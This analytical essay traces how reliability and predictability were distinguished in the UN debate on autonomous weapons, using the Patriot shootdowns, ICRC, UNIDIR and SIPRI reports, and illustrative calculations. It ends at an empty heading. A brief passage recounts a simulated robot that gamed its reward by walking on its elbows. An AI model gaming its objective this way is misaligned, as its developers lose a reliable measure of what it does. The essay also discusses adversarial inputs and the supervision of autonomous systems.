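# Reliability and predictability in the debate on autonomous weapons

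## Why reliability alone stopped being enough, 2003 to 2018

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. A person decides whether, where and for how long to activate it, and its sensors and software then determine what it hits and when. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and reliability and predictability come up repeatedly in their discussions. Reliability is how consistently a system functions as intended, or in effect how often it fails. Predictability is how well people can foresee what the system will do and what effects it will have. A weapon can be reliable without being predictable, because it can work as designed almost every time and still have effects that its user could not foresee.

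Some autonomous weapons have been in service for years. In March 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, held a meeting of states and specialists to study them. The ICRC's report of the meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), covers C-RAM, which shoots down rockets, shells and mortar rounds heading for military bases, and Trophy, which protects tanks. Trophy's radar detects an incoming rocket-propelled grenade, its computer calculates whether the grenade will hit, and if so the system fires small metal balls at it. Other weapons search for targets, such as the Harpy, a loitering munition that flies over an area until it finds a radar, then dives on it and explodes. Some participants at the meeting thought a definition broad enough to cover all these weapons was unsuitable for regulation, because it includes weapons that states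 already regard as lawful.

### The CCW and the law of attack

The main forum for the debate is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016. They then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in Geneva in November 2017. The "experts" are national delegations, and the group works by consensus, so one state can block a text, including the draft rules the group took up later.

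International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons whatever the GGE agrees. The three IHL rules that matter most here all require some idea, beforehand, of what the weapon will do. Distinction obliges attackers to direct force at combatants and military objectives and to spare civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions oblige attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets, to choose means that keep civilian harm down, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. One speaker at the ICRC meeting said that a commander who does not know when, how and where a machine will attack cannot carry out these duties.

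### What engineers mean by reliability

Weapons engineers had a well-developed answer to the narrower question of how reliable a weapon is. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *reliability* as the probability of performing as required over a time interval, under given conditions. Engineers estimate that probability from trials. For a weapon that works only once, such as a missile, they use the proportion of launches that succeed, so if 95 of 100 test missiles work, the estimate is 0.95. In *What is reliability?*, a NASA guide, Adams adds that the estimate should come with an interval showing how uncertain it is. Even 300 launches without a failure establish with 95 per cent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

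For equipment that runs continuously, such as a radar, engineers divide the total hours on test by the number of failures. Five failures in 1,000 hours give a mean time between failures of 200 hours. If the failure rate is constant, as engineers usually assume, the chance of completing a 20-hour mission without a failure is e^(−20/200), or about 0.90.

The words "given conditions" limit how far a reliability estimate applies. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), a chapter on US defence testing, warns that such estimates represent only the circumstances of the test that produced them, and that no system has a single true mean time between failures. The words "as required" are equally important, because they make success depend on how the requirement is written. If the requirement is to launch, track and destroy whatever the system has classified as hostile, a missile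 that destroys a friendly aircraft misclassified as hostile counts as a success.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

This happened in the first days of the invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system made up of a radar, a crewed control station and launchers. Its computers track objects in the air and classify them as aircraft or as one of several kinds of missile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes two modes of operation in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so in this mode it is an autonomous weapon under the definition above.

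On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed on its screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent the coded query that a friendly aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment answers automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired, killing both men on board the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

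*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot recognised missiles by their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had set criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq had. It also found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the same. The clearest equipment failure was a fault in the Tornado's IFF, most likely a loss of power that gave the airmen no warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode, and much of its communications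 equipment was still in transit from the United States.

The board believed that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the system would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. The board estimated that the operators had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at under ten seconds. On either estimate, the classification software worked as specified and the operators acted as they had been trained to.

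The second case is less clear. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In Hawley's account, radar interference on 2 April produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, this had the effect of an order to fire. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, found no missile there, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

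Central Command gave a different account. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and their matching reports made all of them more confident. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the same summary's finding that soldiers broke the procedures for obtaining launch status, which at least points to the moment Hawley describes. Outside experts in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) suspected that batteries parked close together, an arrangement the Army had never planned for, had picked up one another's radar signals. One of them, Theodore Postol of MIT, also suspected a fault in the interceptor's homing, so a plain malfunction remains possible.

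Officially, the Patriot remained reliable despite the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot battalions "operated reliably". They had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, eight with certain success and one with probable success. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, and the board pointed out that even a very low probability of failure could then produce a shootdown. If there were two million such opportunities, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the expected number of shootdowns would be two, and the chance of at least one would be about 86 per cent. When failures are counted per engagement, as the Army counted them, the rate for the same month is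 18 per cent, because two of the eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

Hawley's 2007 report adds that operational tests before the war had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but this information never reached operator training. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. The testers could therefore have foreseen this kind of error when the operators could not, and a failure rate does not measure that difference.

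### Wallach's case for a new term

In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, presented at the third CCW expert meeting in April 2016, the ethicist Wendell Wallach told delegates that they needed a definition of predictability only because traditional engineering standards of reliability "no longer suffice" for increasingly autonomous computers and robots. Those standards suit machines, because tests and field experience give some certainty about how they will perform, and wear and poor maintenance cause much of their decline in reliability. Software, however, already contains errors when it is released, many of them unknown.

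Wallach's deeper reason was that autonomous systems are complex adaptive systems, which have many interacting parts whose behaviour changes with their surroundings. Such systems occasionally act in unexpected ways and can reorganise abruptly at a tipping point. They can also show properties that no single part has, so their makers may understand every component and still miss what the components do together. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives an example from ordinary software. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. The testers had not found out what the software would do at the line, even though everyone knew where it was.

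Wallach thought only exhaustive testing could find such behaviour, but complex systems have too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Thirty conditions that can each be on or off already make more than a billion combinations. Every corrected error or new feature can also change how the system behaves, so the system has to be tested again. Learning systems are even harder to test, because learning can change the algorithm that processes the information.

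The Patriot offers some support for this. After 2003 the Army wrote a new software build to fix the problems, spent autumn 2005 to summer 2006 preparing a unit to use it, and then tested it. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents like those of the war were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, and that the Army's evaluators judged the build too demanding for crews with standard training. This software did not learn in the field, so testers could at least repeat a trial. A weapon that does keep learning has no settled version to test. Wallach's argument is hard to answer for such weapons, although part of it no longer applies if the military freezes the software before deployment.

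Wallach's definition of predictability is more conservative than the argument. For Wallach, a weapon is predictable if, within the task limits of its design, "the anticipated behavior will be realized, yielding the intended result", and in theory this can be expressed as a probability. That is close to the engineers' definition of reliability as "performing as required" under "given conditions". Both measure how often a system does its job within the limits set for it. A Harpy that found and destroyed a radar on every flight would meet both definitions perfectly, even if the person who launched it had no idea which radar it would find or who was standing next to it. The ICRC's 2019 definitions distinguish reliability from predictability.

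### Scharre on rare failures and many copies

Paul Scharre, then at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, had published the F-22 example two months earlier in a study of safety that did not cover the law. He treats risk as two quantities, the probability of a failure and the damage it does before someone can intervene, and the damage can grow while the probability stays the same.

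The HARM, a missile that its operator fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes, while the Harpy flies for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same seeker, and it mistook one in every 1,000 harmless objects it examined for a target, a HARM that passed two harmless objects would have a 0.2 per cent chance of attacking one. A Harpy that passed 200 would have a chance of about 18 per cent. The weapons also differ when the seeker makes no mistakes, because the HARM's operator can ask whether a particular radar stands near civilians, while the Harpy's operator can only weigh the likely harm from attacking radars in the area in general.

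Scharre also points out that identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all. If 1,000 weapons each have a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day, and they fail independently, there will be one bad attack a day on average, and ten or more on the same day about once in nine million days. If instead they share a flaw that some unusual condition triggers one day in a thousand, the average is the same, but all 1,000 weapons attack the wrong target on that day and none do on the other 999. Testing the weapons one at a time would show the same failure rate in both cases.

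Scharre argued that complex systems may behave predictably in most conditions, but that their operators become less sure of where those conditions end. He called the idea that such systems are simply unpredictable a common misunderstanding. On his account, effective control requires an operator who can predict how the system will behave in the environment where it is used. This is closer to the later definitions than Wallach's wording is.

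### People and older weapons surprise too

One objection is that none of this is unique to autonomous weapons. Whoever lays a mine does not know who will step on it. In the same campaign as the Patriot shootdowns, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea, hitting one, whose crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. Some highly automated weapons also have good records. A speaker at the ICRC meeting said that C-RAM, which runs for limited periods and with constantly updated flight paths, had no reported incident of collateral damage in 11 years. Soldiers would also fail a standard of perfect foresight, and a ban on weapons whose effects can surprise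 their users would cover much of what armies already use.

This is a strong reply, and it defeats any argument that treats unpredictability as unique to machines. Scharre accepts that people make terrible mistakes, and even that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. The answer to the reply is that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas thousands of copies of one program might. That seems partly right, but it assumes that people judge independently. The Patriot crews had the same training and looked at the output of the same software. In Central Command's version of the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command centre made the same error within seconds, and each took the others' agreement as confirmation.

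## The ICRC separates the two ideas, 2019

On 20 August 2019 the ICRC submitted a three-page working paper to the GGE with definitions of reliability and predictability under which a weapon can be both highly reliable and highly unpredictable. The paper summarises the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report on how far people can control autonomous systems, which contains the same definitions.

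The ICRC defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. More fully, it describes predictability as knowledge of how the weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, including the effects that will result. It distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing the process by which the system carries out its task (predictability of process), from a broad sense, knowing the outcome of activating it in a particular situation (predictability of effects). The ICRC considers both necessary for compliance with IHL.

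Testers can measure only reliability, although the short version calls both properties measures. Predictability depends on what a person knows about the weapon, so the same weapon can be more predictable to its testers than to its crews, as the Patriot was. The ICRC is mainly concerned with the commander or operator who activates the weapon, because that person must judge whether the attack is lawful.

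### Where the definitions came from

The ICRC had been working towards these definitions for three years. Its record of the 2016 expert meeting explains predictability as "knowledge of how the machine will function in a given context", and reliability as knowledge of how often it will function as intended. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser in the ICRC's legal division, developed these explanations into definitions in a chapter of *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a collection from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. He took the ordinary meaning of each word from the Oxford English Dictionary and applied it to weapons. The 2019 report uses much of the same wording.

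In 2017, however, Davison still used the two terms together, writing that legal reviews of new weapons should establish, with very high confidence, that an autonomous weapon would "predictably and reliably operate as intended". The chapter does not distinguish process from outcome or give an example of a weapon that has one property without the other.

In June 2018 the ICRC held a two-day meeting in Geneva with independent experts in autonomy, AI and robotics. Davison prepared the 2019 report from their discussions and further research. The ICRC presents the conclusions as its own, not the participants', so it is unclear whether the distinction between process and outcome came from the meeting or the drafting. The ICRC published this distinction before Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) described three kinds of predictability, and before the control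 measures that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) developed with the ICRC (2020).

### The mine and the anti-radar munition

The ICRC's first example is the anti-personnel mine, which the US Defense Department's law of war manual counts as a rudimentary autonomous weapon because the victim sets it off. A mine that detonates every time something heavy enough presses on it is reliable. Its process is also predictable, because anyone who knows the trigger weight knows what will set it off. Its effects are unpredictable because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. The ICRC blames this kind of unpredictability for the indiscriminate harm that led states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

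Wallach had traced unpredictability to complexity. A mine has no software and is about as simple as a weapon can be, but its effects are still hard to foresee because its surroundings determine when it goes off.

An anti-radar loitering munition follows the same pattern with much better technology. If it finds a radar signal, flies to the source and explodes every time, and ignores everything except one type of signal, it is reliable and its process is predictable. But the user does not know which radar it will attack, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby. In both examples the user knows the target profile, meaning the set of sensor readings that makes the weapon treat something as a target, but not who or what will match it.

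The ICRC's full definition of reliability, that a weapon functions as intended "without failures (malfunctions) or unintended effects", fits these examples poorly. If unintended effects count, a mine that kills a farmer is unreliable even though its fuse worked, and the distinction between reliability and predictability largely disappears. The examples make sense only if reliability means freedom from malfunction, which is how the ICRC uses the word in the rest of the report.

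The ICRC also mentions the reverse case, a system whose functioning and likely effects are predictable but which often fails. Suppose a user sends an anti-radar munition to search a small patch of open sea where the only radar is on an enemy warship, and the munition's seeker fails to start four times in ten. The user can foresee that the munition will either hit the warship or fall into the water. It is a poor weapon, but it may endanger civilians less than a fully reliable one searching over a city. This holds only if the failures are harmless. Reliability and predictability are distinct, but a lack of reliability can also make a weapon's effects unpredictable, as it would if a fault sent the munition towards a port.

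### A minefield in numbers

Some invented figures illustrate the difference between reliability and predictability. Suppose that a mine detonates with probability *r* when someone steps on it, and that a share *q* of the people who step on such mines are civilians. If the mines work equally well under everyone, 100 steps produce 100 × *r* × *q* detonations under civilians. If *r* is 0.99, that is about 5 on a guarded front line where *q* is 0.05, and about 69 on a path between villages where *q* is 0.7.

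The mines are identical in the two places. Engineers can estimate *r* by pressing on mines and counting the explosions, but they can't learn *q* this way, however many trials they run, because it depends on where the mines lie and who walks there. Better engineering can even increase the harm. On the village path, raising *r* from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the number of civilian detonations from 63 to about 69.

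A commander who knew *q* could foresee the rough total, though not who would die or when. But *q* can change after the mines are laid, because soldiers leave and families come back. UN News' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) describes children as especially vulnerable where displaced families are returning to contaminated land. In The Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026), civilians make up 95 per cent of the 2025 casualties whose status was recorded. This figure suggests that a *q* of 0.7 is plausible, but it is not an estimate of *q*, because it counts casualties rather than steps on mines and includes those caused by other explosives left over from war.

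### The limits of testing

Even *r* is hard to establish for a more complicated weapon. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and it would be lower for any higher failure rate. This is why 300 flawless trials establish the 1 per cent limit. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and like any reliability estimate, it holds only for the conditions tested.

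Like Wallach, the ICRC concluded that exhaustive testing is impossible, and it added that testers cannot know what percentage of a system's possible outputs they have seen. Engineers who test self-driving cars have the same difficulty. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that a car can pass tests covering every listed category of situation and still have an unknown chance of crashing, because that chance depends on how often each situation occurs on the road.

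The mix of questions can have a large effect. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions were of the first kind, about 87 per cent of the answers would be right. With the opposite mix, about 59 per cent would be.

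Testers use simulations to cover more situations, but a simulation's builders must know which situations are critical and how to recreate them. The ICRC warns that checking a simulation's accuracy can itself become an endless problem. Six years later, Zhao and colleagues still found no rigorous way to measure that accuracy and translate it into a level of risk.

A single failure rate can also hide the errors that matter most to civilians, because ignoring a tank and attacking a bus both count as failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a similar problem in software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. They calculated that records that do not separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions, even when assessors try to use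 them cautiously.

In war, an enemy wants the system to fail. The ICRC cites researchers who put small stickers on a stop sign and caused an image-recognition system to read it as a speed limit sign, and others who made a 3-D printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. A failure rate of 1 per cent in trials applies only if the inputs that cause failures turn up by chance. An enemy who discovers one of these inputs can present it every time.

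### What machine learning adds

Most of the autonomous weapons the ICRC considered in 2019 follow rules that programmers wrote. An air-defence system, for example, may fire if an incoming object's speed and trajectory fall within set limits. Someone with access to the code can work out how the system will respond to a given input, but not which inputs it will receive.

With machine learning, developers provide examples instead of rules, and training builds a model from those examples. Neither the developer nor the user knows exactly what the system has learned. In one ICRC example, an algorithm trained on pictures of cats on chairs may recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or classify a picture of a chair as a cat. A weapon trained on photographs of tanks in army depots could similarly learn to recognise depots. In the ICRC's terms, autonomy already makes a weapon's effects unpredictable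 to some degree, and machine learning makes its process unpredictable too.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, can produce odder results. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot whose developers rewarded it for walking with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. It learned to flip over and walk on its elbows, which fully met the developers' measure because its feet never touched the ground.

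Some systems keep learning after deployment. The ICRC found that most civilian developers stop training before deployment because continuing it leads to more errors. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, notes that treating a failure rate as constant assumes that neither the system nor its operating conditions change. A participant at the ICRC meeting in 2016 argued that a system that changes its own functioning becomes a new weapon and would, in principle, need a new legal review after each change.

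The ICRC goes further and describes machine learning as unpredictable by design. That seems too strong for a system that has stopped learning, which will normally give the same output for the same input. Testers can measure how often such a system is wrong even if they can't explain why, but they no longer have a rule for predicting how it will treat an input they have not tried. They have to rely on tests, with all the limits above, for assurance that they could once get partly from reading the code.

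A less transparent process might also do less harm. Suppose that the mines on the village path carried an image classifier that prevented 90 per cent of the detonations under civilians. Those detonations would fall from about 69 to about 7, even though the people who laid the mines would understand them less well. They could count on this only if the 90 per cent held on that path, at night, in the rain, and for a farmer carrying a hoe. The ICRC doubts that machine learning could ever lawfully control the selection and attack of targets. That doubt is reasonable where nobody can show that test results apply to the place of use, but it does not follow merely because the process is opaque.

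### Is every autonomous weapon unpredictable?

The ICRC acknowledges that, under its definition, every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree. One objection is that this makes the concept useless for regulation, because unpredictability would be either a reason to prohibit every autonomous weapon, including C-RAM and Trophy, which states regard as lawful, or a reason to prohibit none.

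Davison had already treated predictability as a matter of degree in 2017, whereas the objection depends on its being all or nothing. The most predictable weapons are stationary and perform a single task against one type of target, in a simple environment and for a limited time, under a supervisor who can always intervene. Existing missile and rocket defences are like this, and Davison thought a review might find them predictable enough. The least predictable weapons are unsupervised, adapt their behaviour, and search a wide, complex area for many types of target over a long period.

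The 2019 report concludes that users can make a weapon's effects more predictable by limiting its task, its surroundings, the area it covers and the time it runs. Suppose, in another invented example, that in any 100 square kilometres a radar that matches a munition's target profile, and that the user does not know about, switches on once every 50 hours on average. A munition that searches 100 square kilometres for half an hour has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering one. If it searches 1,000 square kilometres for two and a half hours, the chance is about 39 per cent. The munition and its reliability are the same in both cases. The *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022) proposed new law that would include such limits and a ban on unpredictable weapons.

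Limits work only as well as the user knows the place, and places change. At the ICRC meeting in 2016, one participant suggested that the sea was less cluttered than land, and another replied that this was less and less true. Limits on targets alone can also miss part of the danger. A speaker at the same meeting imagined a ground robot with strict instructions about what to attack but complete freedom over its route. In this example, the robot harms civilians by driving through a village on the way.

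A post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous control is human control*, questions whether these weapons make decisions. It describes the software as a decision process that people specified earlier, and so as a means of human control. This is a fair correction to talk of machines choosing whom to kill, but it does not make the effects easier to foresee. A person who sets a mine's trigger weight also specifies in advance what will set it off, without knowing who that will be.

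It is harder to decide how much unpredictability is too much. The ICRC asks whether 94 per cent confidence is enough when an image-recognition system identifies a pedestrian, or whether the figure should be 99.9 per cent, but gives no answer. It doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL except in very narrow scenarios and very simple environments. The definitions do not settle the question, so a government could accept them all and still judge that searching 1,000 square kilometres of empty ocean for two and a half hours is lawful.

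## UNIDIR and SIPRI develop the distinction, 2020 to 2024

Two reports developed the ICRC's distinction in 2020. In June, SIPRI and the ICRC proposed ways for users to limit what an autonomous weapon might do. In September, UNIDIR published Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, which examines what "predictable" and "understandable" mean when applied to military AI. UNIDIR had announced the study in *Mystery Machines* (2020), noting that "significant ambiguity" remained about both words, although they were central to the debate.

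### Three kinds of predictability

Holland Michel distinguishes three meanings of predictability. Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing, earlier use or training. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions on a mission. Predictability of effects is how well they can foresee the results of using it.

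A drone sent into a cave shows the difference. Suppose its navigation software works as well underground as in trials, which makes it technically predictable. Its operators still can't say whether it will turn left or right at the first fork, because they don't know the cave's layout, and they would have little reason to send it if they did. If the drone is only making a map, this hardly matters, since any route produces the same map. If it carries explosives and attacks armed people, its effects depend on who is inside.

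A low failure rate does not make a system predictable either, because it may still fail in ways nobody foresaw. Suppose that two munitions each failed 3 times in 300 trials. The first lost power and fell to the ground all three times. The second circled until its fuel ran out in one trial, flew back to its launcher in another, and attacked a tractor in the third. Both have the same estimated reliability, but only the first munition's user has much idea how it will fail next.

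Holland Michel's terms overlap with the ICRC's, but only predictability of effects means much the same in both. A munition that hits its target 60 per cent of the time in both trials and war is technically predictable but not reliable. Technical predictability also differs from the ICRC's predictability of process, which requires knowing how the system carries out its task. An opaque image classifier that scores as well in the field as in tests has a good deal of technical predictability but very little predictability of process. Operational predictability has no exact counterpart in the ICRC's scheme, which treats the time and place of a strike as part of the outcome.

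These differences matter when a government says that weapons must be predictable, because a manufacturer could meet that demand with technical predictability alone.

### What makes a system more or less predictable

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) later summarised UNIDIR's findings for the GGE in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They write that predictability and understandability are not "static or universally measurable qualities". Both become harder to achieve as the system and its environment become more complex, and both depend on how well the people involved can understand the system. An unchanged weapon can therefore become less predictable if a less experienced crew takes over or the fighting moves into a town. Interactions like those that worried Wallach can have the same effect, for example when the members of a swarm react to one another.

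Understandability is a separate property. In a list of its publications, UNIDIR (2021) explains that AI should do what people expect (predictability) and do it "for intelligible reasons" (understandability). A crew that has often seen its system mistake trees for people at dusk can predict the error without understanding it. Anyone can understand how a mine works without knowing whom it will kill.

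In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) think that users can do without deep knowledge of a system's inner workings if they can predict its operation and foreseeable consequences in the circumstances. Being able to predict these is enough until something goes wrong. Engineers call it "automation surprise" when a machine does something its operators can't explain, and it has contributed to several plane crashes. Investigators also need to understand a weapon after an attack, to find out why it behaved as it did and whether its users could have anticipated the result.

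*The Black Box, Unlocked* ends with five proposals. Holland Michel wanted governments, militaries and engineers to agree on a common vocabulary, learn from civilian work on the same problems, and study what determines the appropriate level of predictability and understandability in a given case. He also proposed developing standard metrics for grading both properties, and finding out whether testing and training can prepare people for systems that stay partly unpredictable.

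The metrics look like the hardest part, because if predictability depends on the crew and the place, a grade holds only for crews and places like those in the test. Spazian and colleagues call developing such metrics "an open technical challenge". In September 2021, a year after the study came out, UNIDIR held an event for GGE delegates where the open questions still included what counts as "sufficient" predictability and how to measure it (UNIDIR, 2021).

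### Failures that nobody can list in advance

An autonomous system acts on the data it collects. Holland Michel argued in *Known Unknowns* (2021) that these data have to be complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers built and tested it for. War makes all of this difficult, partly because the enemy may feed the sensors false data. Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", meaning failures that are bound to happen but that nobody can anticipate.

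Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 video demonstration of software that its makers said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers who know about such an error can watch for it. But if an infrared sensor misidentified the heat of several radiators as a group of people, and this error had never come up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

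The error can occur in a system other than the weapon. Holland Michel imagines a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports that an area has very few civilians. Soldiers may have no time to check the report before acting on it, and could then harm civilians with a weapon that works perfectly.

In the press release, UNIDIR (2021) quotes Holland Michel as saying that autonomous systems are "unique" because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" seems too strong, because the software failure that hit the F-22s at the date line was also unforeseen, and those aircraft had pilots. Autonomy matters because there may be nobody to notice such a failure before the weapon fires.

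Known unknowns also make it harder to hold people responsible. Spazian and colleagues argue that if a military has tested a weapon and found no specific reason to expect a particular failure, nobody could reasonably blame it for not preparing for that failure. But autonomous systems are widely known to fail, and this may itself be a reason to anticipate harm.

A rough calculation supports the second argument. Suppose that 2 per cent of munitions of some type fail in ways that nobody can describe beforehand, and that a commander launches 50. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The commander can expect a failure without knowing what it will be, and that seems enough to include it when weighing the likely harm to civilians. However, the 2 per cent figure is hard to establish, because known unknowns tend to come from conditions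 that the tests left out.

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. Even a system with no errors in its design or development may produce formally correct but unwanted results that nobody could have foreseen at deployment.

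Suppose a munition has instructions to attack a tank when a hit is most likely, and it waits until the tank stops at a petrol station in a town. It has hit the right target, so a tester would record a success.

Taddeo and colleagues propose keeping the risk "as low as reasonably practical", a principle they adapt from existing risk management, though someone still has to judge what is reasonable. They would accept less risk where a decision has a greater impact. They also recommend assessing people and machines together as a team, which would at least include the person who decides whether to use the system in a town.

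### Control as a remedy

Boulanin and colleagues approached the problem through IHL, which requires attackers to foresee and limit the effects of their weapons. They call the difficulty of doing so with autonomous weapons the "predictability challenge". They say it arises even with weapons that follow fixed rules, because the consequences of an attack depend on the surroundings at the time. A house may stop being a lawful target when the soldiers inside leave, and civilians may walk up to a target that is still lawful.

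How far ahead the user has to predict depends on when the attack begins. According to one interpretation of IHL, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anyone in the area who matches the target profile. On their view, if the weapon searches for two hours after activation, the user's assumptions have to remain true throughout.

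The report recommends combining three kinds of control:

- **Control over the weapon's parameters.** Users or designers restrict the types of target, the area and duration of the search, and the force of the explosion. They can also build in a mechanism that deactivates the weapon if it leaves its permitted conditions.
- **Control over the environment.** Users choose a place without civilians, or keep civilians out with warnings, barriers and exclusion zones. Armies tried this with fences and signs around minefields, and it failed to protect civilians.
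- **Control through human supervision.** Someone watches the weapon and its surroundings and can intervene or switch it off. Boulanin and colleagues think IHL requires this in all but the most static and predictable situations.

Limits on the weapon and on where it is used make its effects easier to foresee. Supervision instead lets someone correct what nobody foresaw, so a supervisor who can cancel the attack at any moment does not need to know at launch what the street will look like in an hour.

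But people are bad at supervising machines. They may trust a system so much that they stop checking it, or trust it so little that they ignore correct information. Their attention also drifts. Boulanin and colleagues quote a commander of Patriot units who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

More supervisors might help, but they are expensive. The report cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots:

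N(people) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. Two drones with one payload each would need five people. A swarm of 100 would need 201, and few armies would buy a swarm that needed so many people.

### Can better technology solve the problem?

The experts at the June 2019 workshop behind the report disagreed about this. Some expected that engineers could one day design weapons that overcome the difficulties. They saw the limits on autonomy as purely technical, so a more sophisticated weapon could take on more tasks and would need less control during an attack. Others thought that IHL itself sets a limit, because it requires the people who plan and carry out attacks to make judgements about values and context, however advanced the weapon is.

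In practice both groups accepted the three kinds of control, at least for now. They would disagree more sharply if someone built a munition that recognised tanks perfectly and always noticed nearby civilians. The first group could then relax the controls, but the second would object that recognising civilians is not the same as deciding whether their deaths would be excessive compared with the value of the tank.

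Proponents of the technological argument have a good reply to part of this, which is that users may not need to know which target a weapon will hit if they know that it will be a lawful one. Boulanin and colleagues accept something similar in narrow cases. If a weapon attacks only warships or incoming missiles, a user may reasonably assume that everything matching its target profile is a military objective, provided that this is unlikely to change during the operation. A bridge is different because it is a lawful target only while it serves a military purpose. The reply is also weaker on proportionality, since even an attack on a warship could harm civilians on a nearby ferry.

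Under the report's own standard, the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the specific environment and must exercise judgement and intent in the use of force. The report does not express "reasonable certainty" as a percentage.

### SIPRI's scenario exercise

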